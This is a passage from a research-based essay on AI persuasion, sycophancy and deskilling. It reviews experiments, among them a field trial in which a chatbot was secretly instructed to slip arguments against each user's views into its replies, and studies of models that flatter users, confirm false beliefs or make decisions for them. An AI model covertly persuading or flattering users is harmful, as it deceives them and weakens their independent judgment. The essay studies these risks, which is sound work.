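*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to many users with different interests. Competition can protect each of them if providers tailor their assistants to individuals. A provider that must offer everyone the same model may withhold information from all its users because it dislikes what some would do with it. This complicates proposals to ban personalisation as a tool of manipulation. However, a real assistant that knows its user well may also be better at misleading them about which assistant to trust.

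### Children and people in crisis

Mill excluded children from his principle, and the case for free choice is much weaker for them. Barthold argues that bans on AI companions for minors would generally violate the First Amendment. The America First Policy Institute's *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment* (2026) replies that legislatures may require user accounts, age checks and parental controls. It points out that a chatbot, unlike a bookshop, can encourage a child to fall in love with it and keep the relationship secret from their parents.

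The institute has the better argument about children, because a right to judge for oneself requires some ability to judge. Courts may be receptive to this argument. In August, Davila (2026) refused in *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* to block California's limits on "addictive" social media feeds, because the companies had not shown that the limits probably violated their free-speech rights. But age checks burden adults, who may have to identify themselves before asking a private question, much as the Post Office made readers ask for their propaganda.

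Adults in crisis are a harder case. A New York bill would shut down certain companion chatbots for 24 hours after a user expressed thoughts of self-harm, and FIRE objects to such measures on free-speech grounds. Bye and Kuhlmann argue that some isolated people would have nobody to talk to without AI, so a shutdown could leave them alone when they most need help. Directing them to a crisis service while keeping the conversation open seems safer. But someone who is delusional may lack the competence that autonomy requires, and leaving them alone with an assistant that agrees with everything does not respect their choices.

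The people who benefit most from AI may also be the most exposed to its influence. In Beacock and colleagues' study, participants with unstable lives reported the largest gains and used AI with the fewest limits. Those who doubted their own judgment tended to defer to AI more. Banning AI use for everyone in difficulty would hurt many of them, but safeguards that rely on users being confident enough to switch providers would also leave many of them unprotected.

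### When the system shapes the choice

The freedom to stop using an assistant protects people only from influence they can notice, and experiments are needed to find out whether AI can influence people without their noticing. Comparing several assistants may not help if the first has already changed the values a person uses to compare them.

An assistant can also encourage the wish to defer. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) argues that people will hand over more decisions as AI improves, and cites a study in which users preferred a chatbot's legal advice to a lawyer's. The resident might first ask for facts, then for a draft, and finally for instructions on how to vote. Each step could be a reasonable response to good advice. But if the developer had trained the assistant to make people rely on it, the resident's wish to defer would not prove consent, because the training may have produced that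 wish.

Liberals can answer that every wish has causes, including the wishes of regulators. If an outside cause were enough to discredit a choice, nobody's choices would deserve respect and officials could overrule anyone. Critics therefore need to show what is wrong with the particular cause, such as a hidden sponsor or a reward for making users dependent. Liberals have little reason to defend that kind of influence, because the user never agreed to it. But the fact that people trust their assistants and sometimes change their minds is not by itself a reason to intervene.

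## How much does AI change minds in ordinary use?

People who want strong institutions and people who think the threat is overstated disagree partly about how often AI changes minds. In experiments that pay people to discuss a political issue with a chatbot that is trying to persuade them, the average participant moves by about ten points on a hundred-point scale. But when people used a chatbot as they liked for eight weeks while it quietly argued against one of their views, that view hardly changed.

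### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Each participant rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a statement on one of 707 political issues, discussed it for about nine minutes with one of 19 language models, and rated it again. The researchers told the models which side to argue and compared the results with a control group that had no such conversation. They also varied the models and their instructions to see what made them more persuasive.

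| What the researchers changed | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in the model's training | 1.6 |
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| A second model that picked the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies (open-source models) | 2.3 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of just "be persuasive" | 2.3 |
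| Personal information about the participant | 0.4 |

Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, made the least difference. Picking the best of several drafts raised a small open-source model's persuasive effect from about six points to nine, matching the older GPT-4o. Rules that bind only the largest developers would therefore leave persuasive models available to almost anyone.

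The models persuaded mostly by supplying information. Each extra checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in persuasion between experimental conditions. Much of this is persuasion rather than manipulation by the definitions used here, because the models were giving people reasons.

However, some of the reasons were false. In fact-checking, 81 per cent of all the claims were rated accurate, but the newer GPT-4o scored only 62 per cent when told to use information, against 78 per cent with other instructions. The researchers estimated that a model combining all the most persuasive features would move people by 15.9 points, and that 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate. Falsehood itself did not seem to help, because one model that the researchers told to make things up became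 less accurate but no more persuasive. The errors look like a by-product of making so many claims. The resident deciding about the forest could still sincerely change their mind based partly on invented facts.

### Against the best human persuaders

A ten-point shift would matter less if a good human advocate could achieve the same. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested this in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who were not told whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did, 5.9 points further than professional canvassers, and 8.2 points further than ordinary members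 of the public.

Next, 43 of the debaters came back for coaching. They practised against the AI, read its instructions and saw what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations. They still lost by 4.1 points. The researchers then made the AI reply at the debaters' pace and length, taking about a minute and a half to send about 55 words instead of sending nearly 300 at once. Its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12.

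This suggests that AI's advantage comes from how much it can write, and that limiting the length of replies would reduce it. A limit would also make assistants less useful to people who want a thorough answer. Relying on people's scrutiny instead looks unpromising, because participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05).

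AI was also better than canvassers at getting people to donate. In a final experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to AI raised the average gift by 21 pence compared with a conversation on a neutral topic, while talking to a canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

All these participants had agreed to a conversation and stayed for it, whereas people using an AI assistant at home discuss the subject only if it comes up.

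### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied what happens when it does have to wait. They built a chatbot with web search, file uploads and a voice mode, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After giving participants four weeks to get used to it, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups.

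For 1,422 people, the chatbot had a secret instruction about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. Whenever a conversation touched on jobs, money, taxes or similar matters, it was supposed to slip in a sentence or two against that person's view of the policy. The other two groups used the chatbot without the instruction. At the end, one of these groups also had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against each person's view.

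The covert arguments moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers are spread). The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a five-point scale, the shifts were 0.05 and 0.49 points. If the participants had been voting on a payment of $1,500 a month, the covert arguments would have changed about 1 vote in 100, and the open conversation about 21 in 100.

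The open and covert arguments concerned the same policy, and the participants came from the same pool and answered the same questions, so the gap must come mainly from how the arguments reached people. But the covert estimates are imprecise. The 0.034 is only just distinguishable from zero, and the margin of error around the one vote in 100 runs from −1.6 to 3.7 votes.

Four in ten people in the covert group never saw the chatbot mention basic income, although the researchers had chosen the topic because it fits many everyday conversations. After five weeks, only a third had seen a mention. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's news digest and suggested economic topics on the home screen, which nearly doubled that share. They estimate that reaching as many people without these changes would have taken another 11 weeks.

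Some participants also noticed the influence. The covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the control group did and was slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company trying to influence its users would have to choose between being effective and being discreet. That seems right when the chatbot has to raise the topic itself. But the differences were small, trust in the chatbot did not fall, and participants knew from the consent form that they might see persuasive material.

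### Exposure times effect

The gap between the open and covert results is easier to understand if persuasion has two steps:

average effect = share of people reached × effect on those reached

When experiments pay people to discuss an issue, nearly all of them do, so the experiments measure only the effect on people who have the discussion. The field trial measured the average effect across all participants, which also depends on what share of them had the discussion.

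Among those who completed the final survey, the secret instruction raised the share who heard the chatbot argue against their view by 51 percentage points. If those arguments had worked as well as the open conversation, which moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, the average shift would have been 0.18 (0.51 × 0.36). It was 0.034, which implies an effect of about 0.07 on those reached (0.034 ÷ 0.51), so an instruction that reached everyone would still have done little. Limited exposure halved the effect, and the weakness of the arguments reduced it by a further factor of five.

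The covert arguments had a weaker effect partly because they were shorter. The chatbot's sentences about basic income came to about 54 words in a typical covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. But people who received the covert arguments did so in 2.7 conversations on average, for a total of roughly 150 words. This was 70 per cent of the number in the open conversation, yet the effect was only a fifth as large. The effect of remarks scattered over weeks has time to fade, and such remarks never answer the listener's objections. Consistent with fading, the effect on those reached was twice as large, at 0.14, among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the arguments in the day before the survey, although the researchers did not choose these people at random.

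Political campaigns also have to get people to engage with a chatbot before it can persuade them. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, found that a chatbot was about as persuasive as a campaign video once people engaged with it. But when the researchers advertised a conversation with a chatbot on Meta's platforms and offered $1 for taking part, only 73 of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement sent at least two messages. If each conversation had a lasting effect of five percentage points, the campaign would win over about four people for every 10,000 who saw the advertisement (0.0088 × 0.05).

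Chen and colleagues nevertheless estimate that a chatbot costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, against $100 for video advertisements. They assumed that the chatbot's effect in real life would be as large as in their survey, but that the video's would be only 1 per cent of its survey effect, the lowest figure given by any of the 12 experts they consulted. At the median expert's figure of 14 per cent, video would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, much less than the chatbot.

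People seldom raise politics with an assistant unprompted, either. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* finds that about half a per cent of American conversations with Claude are about politics, similar to the share about home furnishing, and that only 3 per cent of the political ones end in advice or a recommendation. Someone who has ten conversations a week would discuss politics two or three times a year and get a recommendation about once in 13 years. However, the figure depends on what counts as politics. Velez and colleagues cite data from Anthropic in which 5.75 per cent of conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues, which would be about 30 a year for the same person. A conversation about clearing the forest would probably fall in this broader group.

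In the town where 5,150 residents oppose the development and 4,850 support it, reversing the majority takes 151 changes of mind. If an open conversation converts 21 opponents in 100, as it did on basic income, about 720 opponents would need to have one shortly before the vote. Covert persuasion at one in 100 would convert only about 50, even if all 5,150 opponents used the assistant for eight weeks. At the top of the margin of error, it would convert 190, which is enough. Simon's *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy* argues that AI is unlikely to swing elections soon. The field trial supports this for most contests but does not rule out AI swinging a close one.

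### How long a change of mind lasts

An opinion that shifts during a conversation may shift back before the person acts on it. Several of these experiments questioned people again later.

| Experiment | Effect at first | Effect later | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), political issues | Varied by conversation | After one month | 36–42% |
| Chen and colleagues, immigration | 0.36 points on a five-point scale | 0.21 after five weeks | 57% |
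| Velez and colleagues, a pilot on social media | 0.17 standard deviations | 0.03 after nine weeks | 16% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), political issues | 12.9 points out of 100 | 1.9 after about ten months | 14% |

Human persuasion faded at least as much. In the 2026 experiments, the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. The effect on charitable giving had also vanished about four and a half months later, when the researchers offered participants another £1. If the 720 opponents in the town had their conversations ten months before the vote, and the effect faded at the same rate, most of those converted would have changed back, and the assistant would have needed to talk to nearly all 5,150.

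Fading matters less if the conversations continue. Suppose one conversation a month moves someone by ten points and 40 per cent of any shift remains after each month. The total settles at 10 ÷ (1 − 0.4), or about 17 points. That is an upper guess, because a repeated argument may lose its force. Velez and colleagues surveyed participants every week and saw no sign that the effects built up, but their doses were tiny. They also cancelled a second survey, planned for four weeks after the first, because the initial effect was so small. *Talk2AI* (2026), a collection of repeated persuasive conversations with the same people, notes that research on AI persuasion has often measured attitudes only immediately after a single conversation.

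### What the field trial leaves open

The chatbot in the trial had to find an excuse to mention its subject, but the resident brings up the forest unprompted. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal voter in Los Angeles who asked Claude for strategic voting options to keep a Republican out of the mayoral run-off. Claude recommended the incumbent over another candidate. Such requests are rare, but when a user makes one, a chatbot instructed to raise the subject doesn't have to wait for an opening.

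The pilot in the table better indicates what might happen then. Before the main trial, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had secret instructions either to stress the mental health benefits or to give a balanced account. The one-sided version moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, five times the main trial's covert effect. The researchers also instructed the chatbot to search for sources that supported its side. The pilot was therefore also a small test of slanted search results, though it cannot separate their influence from that of the chatbot's own arguments. The main trial did not alter which sources or news stories the chatbot used to argue its case.

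Results on basic income may not apply to other topics. Few Americans have firm views on it, which should make them easier to persuade. *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary on experiments about candidates for national office, notes that chatbots persuaded only people who initially opposed the candidate, and were least effective in the highly polarised United States. Views on a local development that isn't a partisan issue are probably more like views on basic income than views on a presidential race.

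Most conversations with assistants concern other things, such as work, health, money and relationships, and the trial did not measure whether covert advice changes what people do in those areas. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) finds that a chatbot's effects on attitudes and on behaviour are uncorrelated. Supplying information about an issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the least effective way to get people to sign a petition. An assistant could therefore affect what someone does without changing their opinions. It might also affect what they care about, since *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that interacting with language models temporarily shifts people's value priorities towards a personal focus.

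There is also a gap in the evidence on small shifts that all go the same way. Velez and colleagues had the chatbot argue against each person's own view, so it pushed some people towards basic income and others away from it. A model that acquired a lean in training would push everyone in one direction. In *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026), 616 people in the UK said whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. Most then discussed it aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes, while a control group only recorded their own views. Even when the researchers gave the model no position to defend, it moved people in a feminist direction. It flattered nearly everyone, but the flattery was unrelated to how far they moved. The study covers one topic and an old model, but it shows that a model can influence people without anyone intending it to.

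An assistant's small leans on many issues can add up. Suppose it moves people 0.034 standard deviations to the left on each of 20 issues. If their views on the issues were unrelated, their average position would move by 0.15 of its own standard deviation (0.034 × √20). Political views are usually correlated, and a correlation of 0.3 between issues would reduce the shift to about 0.06. Velez and colleagues reply that a lean across many topics would also give outsiders more chances to detect it.

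### What would settle the question

Covert persuasion has to appear in what an assistant writes, so auditors can look for it. They could put the same questions to each deployed model every week and check whether its answers begin to favor one side. Developers don't always test for this. Before the 2026 midterm elections, Anthropic used more than 600 prompts to check whether Claude searched the web when someone asked about an election. Searching helps keep answers up to date, but the test doesn't measure whether they are slanted.

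Standard questions will also miss what an assistant tells someone who has used it for a year, which only real conversations can show. In 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups study about 250,000 conversations each. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), the groups chose their own questions and could publish unwelcome findings, but they received only counts and summaries. Each study also drew a fresh sample, so nobody could follow a user over time. An audit like this could measure how often Claude volunteers a political opinion, but not whether users adopt that opinion.

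Research on ordinary use also depends on AI companies' cooperation. Guo reports in *We still don't know how people are really using AI* that researchers complain that these companies release only the data they want others to see. One response is the AI Observatory, which pools conversations that users have agreed to share. People who agree to share may differ from those who don't, particularly in how private their conversations are.

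Measuring changes of mind takes large, long field trials. A trial like the one on basic income would need about 5,600 people to finish it, rather than the 2,566 who did, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect as small as 0.034 standard deviations with the usual two-sided test. Detecting an effect half that size would take four times as many people. The trial should last at least a year and cover personal decisions as well as politics.

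A developer could run a randomized trial without making anyone's assistant more manipulative. It could find a bias its model already has, remove it for a random half of the users who agree to take part, and compare the two groups' opinions and choices a year later.

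## Does relying on AI weaken people's judgment?

An assistant that never argues for anything can still affect people's judgment if they let it judge for them. The resident might accept its summary of the forest survey without reading the survey, ask it whether a neighbour who wants the homes is selfish, and send whatever letter it drafts. This could leave the resident with a false belief or a letter they regret, and over time it could make them worse at judging such things alone. Researchers look for the immediate harm in real conversations and in experiments with planted errors. They look for the lasting harm by taking the assistant away and testing what people can still do.

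### A week of conversations with Claude

The forest example comes from the largest study of ordinary AI use. In it, Sharma and colleagues rated 1.5 million conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 for each of the three risks, on a four-level scale from none to severe.

| Risk | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The assistant supports a doubtful belief or leaves a misperception alone | It confirms a delusion or supplies invented information |
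| Distorted value judgments | The user regularly asks it what is right or wrong | The user systematically leaves moral judgments to it |
| Distorted actions | The user hands over some significant decisions | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life |

A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first screened out conversations that were irrelevant to these risks, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest for those risks and for four circumstances that might make harm more likely: treating the assistant as an authority, emotional attachment to it, dependence on it, and personal vulnerability. It then wrote short descriptions of the conversations, and software grouped similar descriptions so the researchers could study patterns without reading private chats.

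Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 of them daily. Severe potential for the other two risks was rarer. Moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three risks appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, and in about 5 per cent of those on health or on society and culture. The rate was below 1 per cent for software development, which made up about 40 per cent of all use.

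The assistant rarely invented facts. It more often agreed too readily, or claimed to know what nobody could know from a chat, such as what a user's partner was thinking. Users usually asked for this, either by asking who was right in a quarrel or by requesting messages to partners and relatives that they could send word for word.

The researchers checked Opus's ratings against human ratings. More than 95 per cent fell within one level of the human rating, and the screening step kept almost 90 per cent of the relevant conversations. But agreement within one level is a loose test on a four-level scale, because it counts "moderate" and "severe" as a match. Severe cases are also so rare that a small error rate could greatly distort the result. If Opus wrongly marked one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, these mistakes alone would amount to 0.05 per cent of all conversations, most of the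 rate it found. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their figures as precise.

### Potential harm and actual harm

A high rating means that harm could easily happen, not that it did. Sharma and colleagues compare the assistant to a doctor, who has great influence over what patients believe and which treatments they get. Whether that influence harms a patient depends on how the doctor uses it.

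Signs of actual harm were rarer. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. In 0.018 per cent, they seemed to have acted against their own values, typically by sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it. One theme in their comments was "it wasn't me". The researchers found no sign of actual harm to value judgments, but this is weak evidence that none occurred, because a user whose values had shifted would have no reason to complain. Regretted messages may also be undercounted, since few people who regret a message go back to tell the chatbot.

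The study also treated each conversation separately, so it can't show how the risk is spread among people. If it were spread evenly, someone who had ten conversations a month about relationships would have a 57 per cent chance each month of at least one with moderate or severe potential (1 − 0.92¹⁰). A developer should then change how the model generally talks about relationships. If a few troubled users accounted for most of these conversations, nearly everyone else would never have one, and the developer would do more good by recognising people in crisis.

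In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. Anthropic had released its first Claude 4 models shortly before, and *HumanAgencyBench* found that they were much worse than their predecessors at keeping social boundaries, so the new models may have contributed to the rise. But the rise continued over several months, and users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different users may have started leaving ratings.

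### Why users approved

In the same ratings, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a larger share of thumbs up than the average conversation, for all three risks. This is the most awkward finding for the technical view. The paper shows the gap in a chart but doesn't state its size in the text.

Users gave ratings well below average when they seemed to have made a judgment or taken an action that was not really theirs, often because they had noticed and regretted it. But ratings stayed above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief. Developers can therefore use thumbs-down ratings to detect harm that users notice, but users who are grateful for a false belief will rate the model highly for it.

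Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which developers can use instead of raw ratings to supply the reward in training. Anthropic had trained the model to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The researchers generated 3,600 artificial conversations and kept the 360 most likely to draw a reply that made the user's judgments for them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each, and the preference model selected the highest-scoring one from increasingly large sets of these replies.

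Suppose half the possible replies to a request would take over the user's judgment, and the preference model picks one reply from a set of eight. If it always ranked such replies lowest, it would pick one only when all eight were of this kind, which happens 0.4 per cent of the time (0.5⁸). If it always ranked them highest, it would pick one 99.6 per cent of the time. If its ranking did not depend on this trait, the rate would be 50 per cent for a set of any size.

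Using the real preference model to choose from more replies barely changed the rate of bad ones. This is better than users' ratings would predict, but it means that training the assistant with this preference model would not reliably remove the problem. The test used artificial requests and a noisy grader, so the true effect could be somewhat different. The preference model sometimes scored a bad reply above a better one, which suggests looking for a remedy in the scoring, since the assistant could already write the better reply.

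Sharma and colleagues offer two explanations for users' approval. Immediate ratings may not reflect what people would want after thinking it over, or people may have a real and lasting wish to defer to AI. The explanation probably differs between the risks. Someone who asks whether their colleagues are plotting against them presumably wants the truth, so if they approve of a false answer, it is probably because they believed it. But a shy person who gets a usable message to send may be glad of it for years. Users who regretted their messages gave low ratings, which suggests that people can sometimes tell when this kind of help has gone wrong.

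### Accepting wrong answers

Real transcripts rarely show what a user would have thought without the assistant. Three experiments in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), with 1,372 participants in all, do show this. Participants answered seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

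Some participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a confident explanation. Participants consulted it on just over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93 per cent of its right answers and 80 per cent of its wrong ones.

In the first experiment, people without the chatbot got 45.8 per cent of the puzzles right. With it, they got 71.0 per cent right when it was accurate and 31.5 per cent when it was wrong. Their confidence was also higher with the chatbot (77 per cent) than without it (65 per cent), and receiving more wrong answers did not noticeably reduce it.

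Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an answer with little scrutiny instead of using it to help them think. The 80 per cent figure somewhat overstates it, because more than half of the answers people gave without the chatbot were also wrong. Many of those who accepted the chatbot's wrong answers would probably have made a mistake anyway.

Relying on the chatbot was also a reasonable bet. If q is the share of puzzles on which it is right, people with access score on average:

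71.0q + 31.5(1 − q)

This exceeds 45.8 when q is above about 0.36, so participants would have gained on average even from a chatbot that was wrong more often than right, provided they used it in the same way. With a chatbot that was right 95 per cent of the time, they would score 69 per cent. These results support deferring to a better source, but they also support Lange's warning against deferring completely. People had trouble telling when to stop deferring, and they get less practice at catching an assistant's mistakes as those mistakes become rarer.

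In the second experiment, some participants had 30 seconds per puzzle. Time pressure lowered scores with and without the chatbot, and frequent users got only 12 per cent of puzzles right when the chatbot was wrong. In the third, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20 per cent in the control group, and accepted slightly more of its correct ones.

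| Third experiment | Control group | Incentives and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Correct when the chatbot was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Correct when the chatbot was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

The incentives and feedback clearly made people think harder, but they had this effect even when people worked without the chatbot. A wrong answer from the chatbot still left people 19 points below what similarly motivated people scored alone, compared with 12 points in the control group. That difference is uncertain because each person answered only one puzzle alone. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, which matters because people seldom get either in everyday life.

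People were more likely to follow AI's errors if they trusted AI more, and less likely to if they scored higher on a short intelligence test or enjoyed thinking hard. People who already check facts will probably benefit most from a general warning to do so.

### When the assistant is taken away

Following a wrong answer is a failure on one occasion. To find out whether people have lost ability, researchers need to compare their unaided work with that of similar people who never had the assistant. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) calls the difference the skilling effect, λ:

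λ = unaided performance after using AI − unaided performance without ever having used it

A negative value means that people lost skill, or failed to gain skill they would otherwise have gained. Employers who measure only aided work can miss this. If better software raises a team's aided accuracy from 85 to 90 per cent while the team's unaided accuracy falls from 70 to 64 per cent, the team will appear to be improving.

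Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, measured this difference in three randomised experiments. Participants worked through fraction problems or reading questions, some with GPT-5 in a sidebar that would give them answers on request. After 10 to 15 minutes, the researchers removed GPT-5 without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Participants could skip any problem without penalty, so the researchers used skipping to measure giving up. The effect sizes below are in standard deviations.

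| Experiment | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Effect size | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, 305 people | 57% | 74% | −0.45 | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design, 585 people | 71% | 77% | −0.20 | 10% | 7% |
| Reading, 168 people | 76% | 89% | −0.42 | 8% | 1% |

The large gap in the first experiment is unreliable. The researchers excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but weak participants with AI could pass by copying its answers. In total, they excluded 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, so the remaining control group was stronger. The second experiment instead selected people using a test they took at the start without AI. There, λ was about −6 points rather than −17, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

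How people used the assistant seemed to matter. In the second experiment, 61 per cent of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. When they later worked alone, they solved 65 per cent of the problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent, almost the same as the control group. The groups had done about equally well at the start, but people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for answers may have cared less about the task. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar pattern for logic puzzles, where later skill depended more on how much people had reasoned for themselves than on how often they had asked for help.

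Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers make ordinary effort feel slow, and that people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they can do. Both explanations are plausible, but some participants may also not have bothered with the last three problems because they had just lost a convenient tool and their pay did not depend on their answers. The experiments don't show whether they would have performed normally the next day.

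A later experiment on fractions found a much smaller loss. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, told participants that they would take a test without AI. The AI assistant they practised with gave guidance unless someone explicitly asked for a result. People who had practised with the assistant got 62 per cent of the test right, against 65 per cent for those who had practised alone. With about 140 people in each group, a gap of three points could easily be due to chance, though the true loss could be as large as six points.

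That experiment was designed mainly to change how people used the assistant without restricting it. After each problem, some participants saw a short note on how much of the work they had handed over and what this meant for their practice. The notes roughly halved the odds that they would ask for a complete answer and raised their odds of solving a test problem by half. Awarding fewer points to people who asked for answers had neither effect. This is modest evidence that people do not have a settled wish to defer, at least when they know that a test is coming, because some changed their behaviour once they could see how much they were handing over.

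People who use AI may overestimate how well they can work without it. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people who had used AI did no better than others once they had to work alone, yet they rated their unaided performance more highly.

### Studies that last longer

The longest record comes from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) examined 3.2 million learning interactions from 2015 to 2025. They compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require manipulating a graph on the screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time students spent on word problems relative to graph problems fell by 27 per cent in college, 31 per cent in high school and 9 per cent in middle school, with no detectable change among ten-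 and eleven-year-olds. In placement tests, students also became quicker at word problems, but only when unsupervised.

College students' knowledge seems to have suffered. On randomly assigned questions in supervised tests, their odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25 per cent relative to graph problems. A fall of that size would reduce a 60 per cent success rate to about 53 per cent. The estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error from a 2 per cent to a 44 per cent fall in the odds.

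Rismanchian and colleagues, several of whom work for the company that owns ALEKS, consider AI the only plausible explanation, because success on word problems rose sharply in unsupervised tests. That rise rules out many other explanations, but perhaps not all. If students' reading had been getting worse for other reasons, their supervised scores on word problems would fall, while chatbots could still raise their unsupervised scores. Nobody observed which students used AI. Even so, the result, its timing and the drop in study time are together good evidence that many students are learning less from their homework.

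Other long studies have more mixed results. In *When AI performs, what remains?*, Riva, La Rocca and colleagues (2026) reviewed several of them and searched for results that contradict the fear that relying on AI erodes skills.

- Bastani and colleagues gave nearly 1,000 high-school students a chatbot for mathematics practice. Unrestricted access raised practice grades by 48 per cent and lowered later exam results by 17 per cent. A version that gave hints instead of solutions largely avoided the loss.
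- Contractor and Reyes found that undergraduates who had used ordinary AI tools to study an unfamiliar topic scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on unaided tests, and the gain was still there a week later. It was larger for those who had asked for explanations than for those who had let the AI write for them.
- Autor and colleagues followed 133 patent lawyers for three months. On a later task without AI, senior lawyers who had used it did better than those who had not, while junior lawyers showed no average gain.
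- Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that customer-support agents kept part of their improvement when their AI assistant went down.
- Budzyń and colleagues found that doctors detected growths in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies without AI before their clinics adopted it, and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. This was not a randomised trial, and the system was an image detector rather than a chatbot.

*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) adds an experiment by Karny and colleagues that detected neither a later loss of skill nor a gain.

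These results disagree much less if learners and experts are considered separately. A student who copies answers never acquires the skill, while a senior lawyer already has it and can learn from what the software does well. The colonoscopy result suggests that experts can still lose skills, but it is the weakest evidence on working professionals because other things may have changed in those clinics at the same time.

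Forgetting how to divide fractions does little harm to an adult's autonomy. Losing the ability to follow an argument or notice an error is more serious, because people need both abilities to decide whom to trust. The reading experiment and the puzzles come closest to measuring those skills. None of these experiments tested whether people get worse at working out what they value, the loss that would matter most to the resident.

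### What training could fix and what it could not

In response to these results, developers could explicitly score replies for whether they leave the user's judgment intact, because the ordinary preference model's scores barely reflected this. They could also make hints the default when someone is learning, and show users how much of the work they are handing over. Both OpenAI and Anthropic already want their models to respect a stated wish to learn. But most of Liu and colleagues' participants simply asked for answers, and a model that takes requests literally will provide them.

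Developers also have a commercial reason not to put many obstacles in users' way. Riva and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which deliberate obstacles made people less likely to accept bad AI advice, but users liked the versions with obstacles less. A student who dislikes getting hints instead of answers can switch to another chatbot in seconds, and the students most inclined to copy answers have the strongest reason to switch.

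Schools and employers can protect people's judgment in ways that an AI developer cannot. A school can hold supervised exams and set aside time for work without AI, and a law firm can have junior lawyers draft some patents without it. A hospital can check every few months how well its doctors detect growths without the software. None of these measures requires monitoring private conversations, but they don't cover people who use AI at home, for whom the assistant's own behaviour may be the only safeguard.

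The findings also cast doubt on a legal protection in Europe, where the law relies on human reviewers to correct automated decisions. If a bank's reviewers followed wrong outputs as often as Shaw and Nave's participants did, four out of five mistaken refusals would go uncorrected. Bank staff have more training and more time than people solving puzzles for a study, so the figure may be much lower. A regulator could measure it by inserting known errors into the files and counting how many the reviewers catch.

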